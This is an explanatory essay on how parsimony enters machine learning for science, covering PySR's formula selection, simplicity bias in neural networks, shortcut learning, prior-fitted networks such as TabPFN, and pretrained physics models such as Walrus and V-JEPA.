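By default, PySR tracks how often formulas of each complexity occur so that it keeps exploring both short and long ones, and it applies no fixed penalty for length during the search. The software or the user applies most of the preference for short formulas at the end, when picking one from the list.

### Picking one formula

Suppose the list contains these three formulas, where the loss is the average squared error:

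| Complexity | Loss | Fall in log loss per unit of added complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | – |
| 7 | 0.001 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 0.0009 | 0.013 |

PySR scores a formula by how much the natural logarithm of the loss falls for each unit of complexity added since the previous formula on the list. Going from complexity 5 to 7 reduces the loss by a factor of 100, so its logarithm falls by 4.6, or 2.3 per added unit. Going from 7 to 15 reduces the logarithm by only 0.105, or 0.013 per added unit. By default, PySR first discards every formula with a loss more than 1.5 times the lowest (above 0.00135 here). It then picks the remaining formula with the highest score, which is the one of complexity 7.

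The factor of 1.5 is a convention, and it can determine which formula PySR chooses. If the longest formula had a loss of 0.0005, the limit would be 0.00075, and PySR would choose that formula even though its score would be only 0.087.

The rule also ignores the number of measurements. If the errors follow a bell curve of unknown width, reducing the loss from 0.001 to 0.0009 saves about 0.076 bits per measurement. With 100 measurements, that is about 8 bits, less than the 32 bits needed for eight extra symbols at 4 bits each, so the shorter formula has the shorter total description. With 10,000 measurements, the saving is about 760 bits, so the longer formula does. PySR would make the same choice in both cases. AI Feynman accounts for the number of measurements, but Udrescu and Tegmark deliberately weakened its effect to favour simpler formulas. With 10,000 measurements, halving the error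 saves 100 bits in their criterion instead of 10,000.

### What the user decides

The user has to choose the permitted symbols before the search starts. PySR allows only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division unless the user adds others. Oscillations are very hard to describe with these four operations. Adding cosine makes them easy to describe but enlarges the search. Leaving out a symbol can also just make formulas longer. Without a symbol for π, for example, AI Feynman needs five symbols to write it as 2·arcsin(1). Adding options can also make SINDy's results worse. On a system of three linear equations, it found the right terms when its library of candidate terms stopped at second or third powers, but not when the library included fourth and fifth powers. Raising a decaying exponential to a power gives another decaying exponential, so combinations of the extra terms could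 imitate the correct ones.

The user can also change how much each symbol adds to a formula's complexity. PySR's *Features and Options* explains how to count a cosine as more complex than a plus sign, or limit what can appear inside it. A ban on cosines inside cosines would have excluded the strange force law that Vafa and colleagues extracted from their transformer. If the user supplies units, PySR can penalise formulas that add a length to a mass. However, it normally lets constants have units too, so an absurd formula can avoid the penalty if its constants have units that make the dimensions match.

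The choice of variables may matter most. If an astronomer records a planet's distance r and its angle θ as seen from the sun, the orbit has the short formula r = p/(1 + e·cos θ), where p and e are constants. If the astronomer records horizontal and vertical positions instead, a formula for one in terms of the other needs a square root and more constants. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) acknowledges that symbolic regression still relies on experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinates. The 2019 extension of SINDy uses a neural network to try to learn suitable coordinates along with the equations, but the user still has to supply the library. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) continues to assume that some library describes the motion with few terms.

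Users also have to decide how to handle noise. If they know how uncertain each measurement is, they can give the precise ones more weight. PySR can also smooth the data with a Gaussian process before the search, but this might remove a sudden jump that a formula could have described.

### Turning a network into a formula

Symbolic regression works poorly with many inputs, so Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, first trained a neural network and then searched for formulas that reproduce its parts. Much like the later solar-system model of Lemos and colleagues, their graph network computed a message for each pair of particles and summed the messages for each particle. But it used a second learned function, rather than Newton's second law, to turn the sum into an acceleration. After training, the researchers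 fitted a formula to each function separately, replaced the functions with the formulas and refitted the constants.

Fitting the two functions separately makes the search much smaller. If each could be any of a billion formulas, searching for both together would mean considering 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for them one at a time would mean considering two billion formulas.

The messages play the role of forces, but a network need not use them that way. With 100 numbers per message and no further restriction, the messages bore almost no relation to the true forces. The researchers therefore tried either limiting each message to as many numbers as there were dimensions of space or penalizing large messages. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, the true force then accounted for about 99% of the variation in the main message components under either method, compared with 0.4%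 under neither. For electrically charged particles, the limit gave about 95% or more, but the size penalty failed, leaving the figure below 1%. So how the designer encodes parsimony can determine whether the messages contain a formula to find.

Cranmer and colleagues recovered known force laws this way. They also found a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter at a place from the mass of nearby structures.

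### Equations proposed by language models

A language model can draw on scientific information from its training text to propose formulas, whereas evolutionary search changes them without using such information. In a typical system, the model receives a description of the variables and generates a formula with unspecified constants. A standard optimization program fits the constants to the data, and the system includes the best formulas so far in the prompt for the next one. The scientific information learned in training acts as a prior, which can favour a physically sensible formula over a shorter one with no physical meaning.

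A language model trained on textbooks can write down Newton's law from the names "mass", "distance" and "gravitational force" without using the data, so a high score on the Feynman equations may reflect only memorization. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) designed the benchmark *LLM-SRBench* to prevent this. Some of its 239 problems put familiar formulas into unfamiliar forms. For example, a model could be asked for the distance between two bodies as a function of their masses and the force. Other problems combine known terms with invented ones, so that the complete equation appears in no textbook.

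Invented terms probably protect better, since a capable model can recall a formula and rearrange it. But they make scientific knowledge less useful than it would be in finding a real law. The best system in the original tests found the correct formula for 31.5% of problems. Language models have improved greatly since early 2025, so this score is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

### Whether a short formula explains anything

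Researchers often say that short equations are interpretable. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022), a review, goes further and calls learned models interpretable if they are expressed as mathematical equations. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, object that this confuses brevity with understanding. They examined 16 papers on finding equations from data and concluded that all treated sparsity as at least part of interpretability, while only two also required a physical mechanism.

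One of their examples is an imaginary experiment on a beam fixed at one end, in which a symbolic regression program finds that a force F bends the beam by

u = aF − bF²

where a and b are positive constants. An engineer can recognise the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as stiffening at large displacements, but only because engineers already know about both. If F were hours of study and u a test score, the same formula would come with no such explanation. In another example, a program finds an equation for a substance in a moving fluid. Three of the terms stand for known processes, and the fourth is equally short but matches nothing in physics. Rowan and Doostan argue that a model is interpretable only if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills an empirical gap in a theory built on such principles. By this definition, a long and ugly formula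 for the energy stored in stretched rubber is interpretable, but Kepler's laws were not until Newton derived them about 70 years later.

Their argument about mechanisms is convincing. They accept its odd consequence that a truly new basic principle is never interpretable. Short formulas also have advantages that do not depend on knowing the mechanism. One is that people can check them. The beam formula implies that beyond F = a/(2b), pushing harder bends the beam less. An engineer can see this without testing and will know not to trust the formula there, whereas the same mistake could stay hidden in a large network.

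Short formulas also often do better on inputs unlike the training data. Many neural networks continue in a straight line beyond the range they were trained on. If such a network learned an inverse-square force perfectly at distances from 1 to 3 and then continued with the same slope, its prediction would reach zero at a distance of 4.5 and change from attraction to repulsion beyond that. The formula 1/r² stays positive at every distance. Cranmer and colleagues reported that the formulas they extracted from their network generalised better than the network did to data unlike the training data. However, the advantage depends on finding the right formula. SINDy's cubic equations for the cylinder were also short, but they failed for flow that had not yet settled.

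Rowan and Doostan see a use for short equations even when nobody can yet explain them. Physicists might one day derive a short equation from first principles, as Newton did with Kepler's laws, but they rarely derive anything that looks like a neural network. Rowan and Doostan doubt that brevity is much use for purely empirical relations, such as how a particular material responds to stretching, because nobody expects to derive those.

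## The preference for simple functions in neural networks, and how synthetic data changes it

Symbolic regression favours short formulas because its software counts symbols. An ordinary neural network has no such count, but it still tends to learn simple functions. This simplicity bias helps explain why large networks often predict well even though they are flexible enough to fit almost any data.

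### Networks that can fit random labels

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones, so that a photograph of a frog might have the label "truck". Large networks fitted these labels almost perfectly. They had memorised the training images, since random labels contain no pattern to learn, and their predictions for new images were useless. When the same networks were trained on the correct labels, they fitted the training images and also classified new ones well.

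*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why standard learning theory cannot account for this. The theory guarantees good predictions only if the learner chooses from a simple class of functions. The networks fitted random labels, so training cannot be limited to a small, simple part of what the architecture allows. Methods designed to discourage complicated solutions don't explain the result either, because Zhang and colleagues switched off three of them and the networks classified new images only slightly less well. Nearly all functions that fit the training images perfectly fail on new images, yet training tends to find one that works.

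### What random weights produce

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies the preference for simple functions in a problem small enough to analyse in detail. The input is a list of seven zeros and ones, and the output is a zero or a one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones, giving the output for each input, describes a function completely. There are therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸).

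Researchers gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and, without training it, recorded which function it computed each time. If every function had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The researchers measured each function's complexity by how well the string representing it compresses under the Lempel–Ziv method, which exploits repeated stretches.

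In networks with random weights, a function's probability fell by roughly half for each extra bit of complexity, much as in the Solomonoff prior. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so such a network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. By contrast, a function picked at random from the full list would nearly always be very complex.

Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of this bias to find out whether it matters for learning. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to the result. With the S-shaped curve tanh, larger initial weights weaken the bias. When they increased the typical size of the weights from 1 to 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the much larger number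 of complex functions. The number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each extra bit multiplies a function's probability by 2^(−0.8) instead of 2^(−1), functions that are 100 bits more complex are, taken together, 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely.

The researchers next trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random gets half of the remaining answers wrong. When the target function was simple, networks with small initial weights made far fewer errors than networks with large ones. The small-weight networks usually found a function simpler than the target, while the large-weight networks usually found a more complex one. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

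Larger initial weights could also have harmed training in some other way. To check this, Mingard and colleagues used the untrained networks to predict how complex the trained ones would be. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by the probability that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. The predictions closely matched the trained networks for both sizes of initial weight, which is good evidence that most of the bias in this problem existed before training. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a consequence of this bias, which is that if the target is simple, it takes relatively few random draws of the weights to find a network that fits the data.

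The pattern was similar for images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Larger initial weights led to more errors on new images, and the difference shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the explanation relies on the results resembling those from the smaller problem. Mingard and colleagues also expect biases from training itself to contribute to the success of large language models.

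### Simple for which network?

A function can have a very short description and still be hard for a network to learn. One example is the parity function, which returns 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd. A programmer can write it in one line, but flipping any single bit of the input changes the answer, and functions this sensitive to each input are hard for standard networks to learn.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) traced the preference for simple functions to particular components of the network. They gave networks random weights and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways: how rapidly they oscillate, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and how well they compress. The three measures agreed closely. Networks with the popular activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive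 ones unchanged, nearly always computed simple functions, regardless of the size of the weights or the number of layers. With tanh or sine, larger weights or more layers made the functions much more complex.

A single unit shows the difference between ReLU and sine. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 100 multiplies its output by 100 but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. But between −1 and 1, sin(x) completes about a third of an oscillation, while sin(100x) completes about 32.

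Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, strongly favour simple functions. The multiplications inside a transformer's attention layers have the opposite effect. Making layers wider changes which functions a network can represent but not how complex its typical function is. An earlier paper, *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019), examined samples of 10,000 random networks with seven binary inputs. Under one design, a single function could account for more than 10% of the sample, while under another no function appeared twice.

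These differences persist after training. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add up a list of whole numbers, divide the total by M, and report whether the remainder was in the lower half of its range. The rule is equally short for every M, but the answer changes more often as M gets smaller. A ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers adjusted the scale of the inputs to each activation function.

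Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward simple functions, which gives equal weight to slow and fast oscillations, and found it practically useless.

### Whether the bias explains success

Mingard and colleagues attribute the success of neural networks to their bias toward simple functions together with structure in the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this leaves the most important step unexplained, because they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good predictions. If a network works well because it prefers smooth functions, we still need to explain why the right function is smooth. The preference for smooth functions is an assumption about the data, and calling smoothness "simplicity" makes it sound like an established principle.

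*Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the related criticism that saying a network favours simplicity in general is uninformative, because any method of prediction favours short descriptions in some language. The paper also questions whether the bias measured by Mingard and colleagues can meaningfully stand in for Solomonoff's universal prior. Others have tried to make the connection more exact. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), for example, argues that choosing the smallest weights that fit the data already strongly favours functions with short programs. Even if this is right, it doesn't explain why the preference succeeds.

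These criticisms don't undermine the experiment, in which Mingard and colleagues specified one measure of complexity, changed the network's bias on that measure, and showed that predictions got worse for targets that were simple on the same measure. But the criticisms do rule out using the result as a general argument for simple theories. Norton's view that simplicity stands in for facts about the subject fits this case well. A ReLU network is a good choice for recognising objects because similar images usually show similar things.

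### Shortcuts

The preference for simple functions does harm when the training data contain an easy pattern that won't hold in new data. A network then tends to learn the easy pattern and ignore a harder one that is more reliable. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this preference with images made of two tiles, one showing a handwritten digit and the other an object such as a car or a frog. During training, the digit and the object always indicated the same one of ten classes, so a network could classify every image correctly using either. The researchers then tested the network on images in which one tile matched the correct class and the other was random. When the digit was random, a standard ReLU network scored about 10%, no better than chance. It had learned to recognise the digits, which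 are easier, but had learned nothing useful about the objects.

Nothing in the training data showed that the objects were the better guide, so the network made no mistake under its loss function. A scientist could easily create the same situation by accident. If one hospital treats most of the severe cases of a disease and its scanner leaves a faint mark on every image, a network could learn to detect the mark, and it would still pass a test on held-back images from the same hospitals.

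Teney and colleagues could change which tile the network used by changing only the activation function. They let this function take almost any shape and adjusted it over many training runs, scoring each candidate on images in which only the object was informative. A new network with the resulting function relied more on the objects, but with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits.

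A simple solution can also win when it fits the data slightly worse. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain this with a result about Bayesian learning, and worry that it could lead AI systems to learn simple but misaligned goals. For n training examples, the learner approximately favours the solution with the lowest value of:

n × (average loss) + c × ln n

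Here c measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a shortcut has an average loss 0.01 higher than the correct solution, but its c is lower by 5. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut's fit term is 10 higher and its complexity term is about 35 lower, so the learner selects the shortcut. With 10,000 examples, the fit term is 100 higher and the complexity term is about 46 lower, so the learner selects the correct solution. More data therefore help if the shortcut fails on some of the examples. In the tile experiment, the shortcut never failed during training, so more images of the same kind would have made no difference.

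*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* suggests reversing Occam's razor for difficult problems, because a trivial solution to a problem that has resisted engineers for decades is probably a shortcut. The paper proposes training a very small network first and treating its success as a warning. The check is sensible, but it requires knowing that the problem is hard, and it would have counted against Newton's law as an explanation of the planets' orbits.

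### When the default is wrong for the data

The usual bias toward simple functions is also unsuitable in cases that don't involve shortcuts. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that the bias's role differs even among image tasks. The problem is greater for tables, such as a spreadsheet with one row per patient and one column per measurement. A small change in a column's value can completely change the answer, for example when the value represents the day of the week and shops close on Sundays. ReLU networks tend to smooth over such jumps.

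In the same 2025 paper, Teney and colleagues compared methods on 16 tables of real data. Ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Networks with activation functions learned for each dataset closed the gap, and did even better when each column had its own learned function. The most accurate networks were simple for some tables and complex for others.

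A learned activation function can also transfer to new problems. The researchers learned a single function from 22 arithmetic tasks, and networks using it averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. But it is hard to tell what assumptions such a function expresses. A scientist who expects a phenomenon to have few causes, or to follow a particular kind of law, would have no obvious way to design an activation function that favours such explanations.

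### Supplying a prior through examples

Prior-fitted networks make the assumptions explicit. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced them in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. The designer writes a program that generates artificial datasets, and the network learns to make predictions from those:

1. Draw a rule at random from the prior, such as a straight line with a random slope.
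2. Use the rule to generate a small dataset, including any noise.
3. Give a transformer most of the examples with their answers, and the remaining examples without them.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights to give the missing answers a higher probability.
5. Repeat with a new rule, millions of times.

After this pretraining, the weights stay fixed. The user gives the network a real dataset as input, and it returns predictions for the unlabelled examples in a single pass.

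A coin example shows why a network trained this way approximates Bayesian prediction. Suppose each artificial dataset comes from a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Among all the datasets that begin with seven heads in ten tosses, the next toss is heads two thirds of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome, and its average over these datasets is smallest when the network gives heads a probability of two thirds. Bayes' rule gives exactly the same probability, so the network can learn to make the Bayesian prediction without anyone programming the rule or calculating a marginal likelihood.

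To encode parsimony, the designer makes simple rules more common in the synthetic data. In the earlier example, the function x and a cubic fitted the same three observations. Suppose the generator can produce only these two functions and produces x nine times as often as the cubic. For the input 0, a well-trained network will then assign a probability of 90% to 0, the answer from x, and 10% to 9, the answer from the cubic. The more complex hypothesis remains under consideration, as Dominitz and Manski recommend, and further data can make it the more probable one.

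### TabPFN

TabPFN, the best-known prior-fitted network, is built for tables. Its synthetic-data generator draws a random diagram of causes and effects, gives each link a random function, and passes random numbers through the diagram. It then uses some variables as columns and another as the quantity to predict. The first version, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described in *TabPFN* (2022), favoured diagrams with few variables and parameters. It could handle about 1,000 training rows.

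The 2025 version appeared in *Nature* as *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. Hollmann and colleagues pretrained it on about 130 million artificial datasets. On tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, it predicted better than the earlier methods they tested. For classification, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest competing methods tuned for four hours. The 2.8 seconds exclude pretraining, but the developers do that only once, and the same network then works for any suitable table.

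TabPFN replaces an ordinary ReLU network's preference for smooth functions with a preference for simple causal structure, which comes from its synthetic data generator. The causal links can contain sharp thresholds, so a table with few causes and sudden jumps is a normal case for TabPFN. This probably helps with the kind of tables that Teney and colleagues studied. But the *Nature* results don't show how much of the improvement comes from parsimony, because the generator also imitates many other features of real tables, such as categories and missing values.

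TabPFN-2.5, a later version released in 2025, extends the method to larger tables, with up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. Another version, Real-TabPFN, continues training on real tables after the artificial ones. This improves its predictions, which suggests that the artificial tables lacked some regularities of real ones.

### Training on random programs

TabPFN's prior covers tables, while Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to use the broadest prior available, Solomonoff's, which favours short programs. Nobody can calculate its predictions exactly, but drawing examples from it is easy. A computer generates a program by choosing each bit at random, with equal odds of 0 or 1, then runs it and records the output, and short programs automatically come up more often.

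This prior is attractive because it limits how many mistakes a learner can make. Suppose a program of N bits generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and the learner always predicts the symbol favoured by most of the remaining weight. Each mistake eliminates at least half of that weight. The correct program starts with a weight of 2^(−N) and keeps it, so the learner can make at most N mistakes, however long the sequence is.

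Because some programs never stop, Grau-Moya and colleagues limited the programs' length, number of steps and output length. These limits change the meaning of simplicity, because the training data now favour programs that are both short and fast. For example, a short program that calculates the digits of π from the trillionth place onward has a large weight in Solomonoff's prior, but it would run out of time before printing any output, so the network would never be trained on it.

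Most random programs are also uninteresting. The researchers made some instructions more likely than others, which increased the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They proved that, under mild conditions, sampling programs this way gives a Solomonoff prior for a different programming language, so a guarantee of the same kind still holds.

Larger networks learned to predict the programs' outputs better, and large transformers trained on these outputs also did better on other kinds of sequence. In a separate test, the researchers trained networks on sequences whose next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The largest transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time) matched an exact Bayesian method for this problem. This shows that a network can learn Bayesian prediction over a large family of hypotheses. It is weaker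 evidence about Solomonoff prediction, because there are no exact answers to compare with. The theory assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent and learn the ideal predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

### The limits of a synthetic prior

Prior-fitted networks are the clearest case of networks learning Occam's razor through pretraining. In an ordinary network, the preference for simplicity is a side effect of the activation function and the initial weights, and researchers have to measure it afterwards. In a prior-fitted network, the preference comes from the synthetic training data, which is generated by a program that scientists can read, criticise and change. The network's own bias still affects how well it learns to imitate Bayesian prediction, but pretraining on more datasets can reduce this influence.

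The designer must be able to sample from the prior, though. A physicist can easily generate solar systems with many different force laws, because each law is a formula. But a designer cannot generate examples of theories that nobody can yet express, or of "elegant" laws before someone has specified what makes a law elegant. The generator must also be fast. If each artificial dataset required a week-long climate simulation, a million of them would take about 19,000 years on one computer.

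The real data may also fall outside the prior. Suppose the generator produces only coins with a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and a real coin gives 900 heads in 1,000 tosses. Exact Bayesian prediction would put the probability of heads just below 0.6 and would never exceed 0.6, even with more tosses. A network might do better or worse, because its training data included no such sequence and so did not determine its answer. Users can guard against this problem by comparing the network with other methods on some of their own held-back data, but this works only if those data resemble the cases they care about.

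Even with a suitable prior, the network outputs predictions, not the rule behind them. TabPFN, for example, doesn't output the most likely causal diagram. The planetary transformer of Vafa and colleagues had a similar limitation, even though all its simulated training data obeyed Newton's law.

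## Self-supervised pretraining on physical data

TabPFN gets its assumptions from artificial tables, which its designers had to write a program to generate. Physicists already have simulations, which generate data from known laws, and large archives of measurements. Miles Cranmer and his colleagues at Polymathic AI pretrain models on such data, hoping the models will learn what is physically reasonable.

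In the Quanta Magazine interview, Cranmer described the problem as a lack of memory. A new physical theory has to agree with the observations that earlier theories explained, but a neural network is normally trained from scratch, so it tends to do badly on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike its training data. Cranmer hopes that a pretrained model in an unfamiliar situation will behave reasonably "rather than making some insane prediction". Scientists could then train a model on plentiful simulations and correct it with a few expensive experiments.

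Researchers hope that pretraining on physical data will improve predictions when experimental data are scarce and, more ambitiously, that the model will learn the laws behind the data. So far, the evidence for improved predictions is stronger.

### Predicting the next step or a missing part

Next-step prediction is one kind of self-supervised training. The model receives a few frames of a simulation and predicts the next one, and training reduces the difference between the predicted frame and the actual frame. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own prediction as input and predicts again. In masked prediction, another kind, the model fills in a hidden part of the data, such as a region of a video.

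Predicting the next measurement could teach a model physics, as a falling ball shows. Suppose a ball is dropped from 5 metres and its height is measured every tenth of a second. The first three measurements after its release are 4.95, 4.80 and 4.56 metres, and the next is 4.22. A model that repeats the last height is wrong by 34 centimetres, and one that assumes constant speed is wrong by about 10. A model that assumes constant acceleration is almost exactly right, so reducing the loss moves the model towards the law. But training favours only what improves the prediction. Without air resistance, the ball's mass doesn't affect its fall, so representing the mass wouldn't reduce the loss, although a physicist would need it to calculate the force.

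Polymathic AI's Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, pretrained on simulations of 19 kinds of physical system, including sound waves and several types of fluid flow. It predicts how each frame will differ from the last. In *Frozen in Time*, Mian, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) compared it with a forecast that simply copies the previous frame. On ten of the pretraining datasets, Walrus's error was between 2.5 and 126 times smaller. The comparison matters because copying can have a low error when frames are close together. For a simulated layer of fluid covering a planet, the error was only 2.6% for copying and 0.07% for Walrus.

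### What pretraining adds when experiments are scarce

Mian and colleagues then adapted Walrus to measurements of a real fluid flowing past a cylinder and forming a trail of alternating vortices. The pretraining data contained no flow past cylinders and no real measurements. They trained one copy of Walrus directly on the measurements and another on simulations of the same flow before the measurements. The errors below are for forecasts of 64 steps, scaled so that predicting the average velocity everywhere would give an error of about 1.

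| Rounds of training on real data | Error without cylinder simulations | Error with cylinder simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.90 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Before it saw any real data, the copy without cylinder simulations did far worse than predicting the average velocity, so broad pretraining had not given it a reasonable long forecast for this flow. Simulations of the same system reduced the error by a factor of five, but the advantage shrank to about 10% after 100 rounds, mostly in the later steps of the forecast. Because both copies started from the pretrained Walrus, the experiment measures the value of closely matched simulations, not of broad pretraining. Mian and colleagues ran each version only once.

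A related experiment is more encouraging. According to Mian and colleagues' summary of *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Walrus on a handful of simulations of a heavy fluid mixing with a lighter one beneath it, then applied it to laboratory measurements of the same process. The mixing layer tends to grow at a different rate in simulations than in experiments. Although Walrus had never trained on an experiment, its forecasts moved from the range typical of the simulations into the range seen in the laboratory. This is the result Cranmer hoped for, but it covers only one type of flow.

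The most direct test of broad pretraining would compare a model pretrained on one field and fine-tuned on another with a model trained only on the second, using the same amount of computation. The astrophysicist Shirley Ho, who also works on Polymathic AI, proposes this test in her essay *Building an AI Polymath* (2026). She reports, without giving figures, that pretraining has done better in small and some medium-sized tests. For example, pretraining on simulations of biological fluids or oceans improved models of fluids in aerodynamics or astrophysics.

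The gain from pretraining can be small when the new problem involves different physics. *GeoPT* (2026) describes a model pretrained on three-dimensional shapes combined with varied artificial motion. On a problem about how light bounces between surfaces, its average error was 0.090, compared with 0.097 for a model trained from scratch, a reduction of about 7%. Some of the gain may also come from learning to compress each frame of data, which need not involve learning how one frame leads to the next. Physics models usually compress each frame before predicting the next one, and *On the Value of Tokeniser Pretraining in Physics Foundation Models* (Sotoudeh, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) found that training the compressing component first makes the whole process more computationally efficient.

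Ho suggests that, with enough data, large models can learn the laws of nature without built-in symmetries or conservation laws, though she expects the right balance between data and built-in assumptions to be surprising. The errors reported for Walrus can't show whether this is true, because they measure the difference between predicted and true values at each point. Mian and colleagues warn that a model can do well on this measure while violating a conservation law. Even very small violations ruined the water simulations of Bigi and colleagues.

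### How fine-tuning erases what a model has learned

Further training cannot remove a symmetry built into the architecture, but fine-tuning can erase what a model learned in pretraining, because it changes the weights that store it. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

Mian and colleagues fine-tuned Walrus on simulated cylinders, then tested it again on the pretraining datasets. After only 20 rounds of fine-tuning, the error on one set of simulated waves had increased 35-fold, though it was still below 4% because the original error was tiny. The error for sound waves in a maze rose from about 4% to 40%, which makes the model nearly useless for that problem. At the other extreme, the error for magnetised fluids increased by only 7%.

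Two measurements taken before fine-tuning accounted for 82% of the variation in the damage. The damage was greater for datasets whose frames changed a lot from one to the next, and for datasets that Walrus represented similarly to the cylinder simulations. This makes sense, since fine-tuning on cylinders mostly alters the parts of the network used for cylinders. However, the result comes from ten datasets and one fine-tuning task, and the researchers used the same datasets to choose the layer at which they measured similarity.

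Training on real data then damaged what Walrus had learned from the simulated cylinders, raising its error from 0.045 to 0.377. When simulations made up 1% of the training examples, the error stayed below 0.13. Replaying old data can therefore limit the damage with few examples, but it requires access to that data. It also preserves only what the developer thinks to replay, and Mian and colleagues replayed the cylinder simulations but not the original pretraining data.

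Pretraining also failed to rule out a plainly unphysical forecast. Walrus normally rescales each example by the typical size of its own values. When Mian and colleagues kept this setting for the real cylinder flow, the vortices in the forecasts stopped moving because the model had learned the shortcut of predicting almost no change. Using the same scale for the whole dataset solved the problem, so the forecast depended more on how the input was scaled than on what Walrus had learned about moving fluids.

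### Detecting impossible events in video

Ordinary video contains far more variety than physics simulations, but nobody labels the forces in it. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, studied whether a network can still learn how objects behave. They tested V-JEPA, a video model from Meta that uses masked prediction:

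1. Software hides a large block of the picture for the whole length of a clip.
2. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into a list of numbers called a representation.
3. A second network predicts the representation of the hidden part.
4. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the representation computed from the complete video.

A model that predicts the pixels of a video has to predict the position of every leaf on a windblown tree. V-JEPA instead predicts a learned representation of the video, which can leave out such details if they are unpredictable. But prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every video the same representation. To help prevent this, V-JEPA computes the target representations with a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the encoder.

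The researchers borrowed their test from studies of infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. They showed V-JEPA pairs of nearly identical videos, one of which broke a physical rule. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and come out again in one video but never reappear in the other. They measured surprise by the size of the model's prediction error, and counted the model as correct on a pair if the error was larger for the impossible video.

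V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. The language models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Garrido and colleagues also chose the number of past frames that gave the best score for each model and each physical property. This treats the models equally but probably raises all their scores.

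The averages combine very different scores for individual physical properties. A smaller version of V-JEPA scored 86% on IntPhys videos of vanishing objects, compared with 51% for untrained networks. On GRASP videos testing whether unsupported objects fall, it scored 98%. Untrained networks scored 58% on these videos, so part of the difference between possible and impossible videos must be visible without any knowledge of physics. V-JEPA was not significantly better than an untrained network on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that the model processes too few frames per second to capture them.

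Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire intuitive physics without the built-in knowledge of objects that some psychologists believe infants have. Their experiments support this for object permanence. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, still scored above 70% on every property they considered. Changing how the software hides parts of the video had a fairly small effect, but the choice of videos mattered a great deal. Tutorials, such as cooking lessons, worked best, while short clips of people handling objects left the model close to chance. Recognising that a ball should not vanish also requires much less than knowing the laws of mechanics, which are mostly about the interactions that V-JEPA failed to learn.

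IntPhys is also fairly easy. *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes the original scenes as very basic and not fully realistic. The new benchmark uses photorealistic scenes with complex lighting, moving shadows and sometimes a moving camera. A model that relies on simple visual cues would do much worse on these. V-JEPA's lower scores on GRASP and InfLevel also suggest that its success on IntPhys doesn't fully carry over to other kinds of scene.

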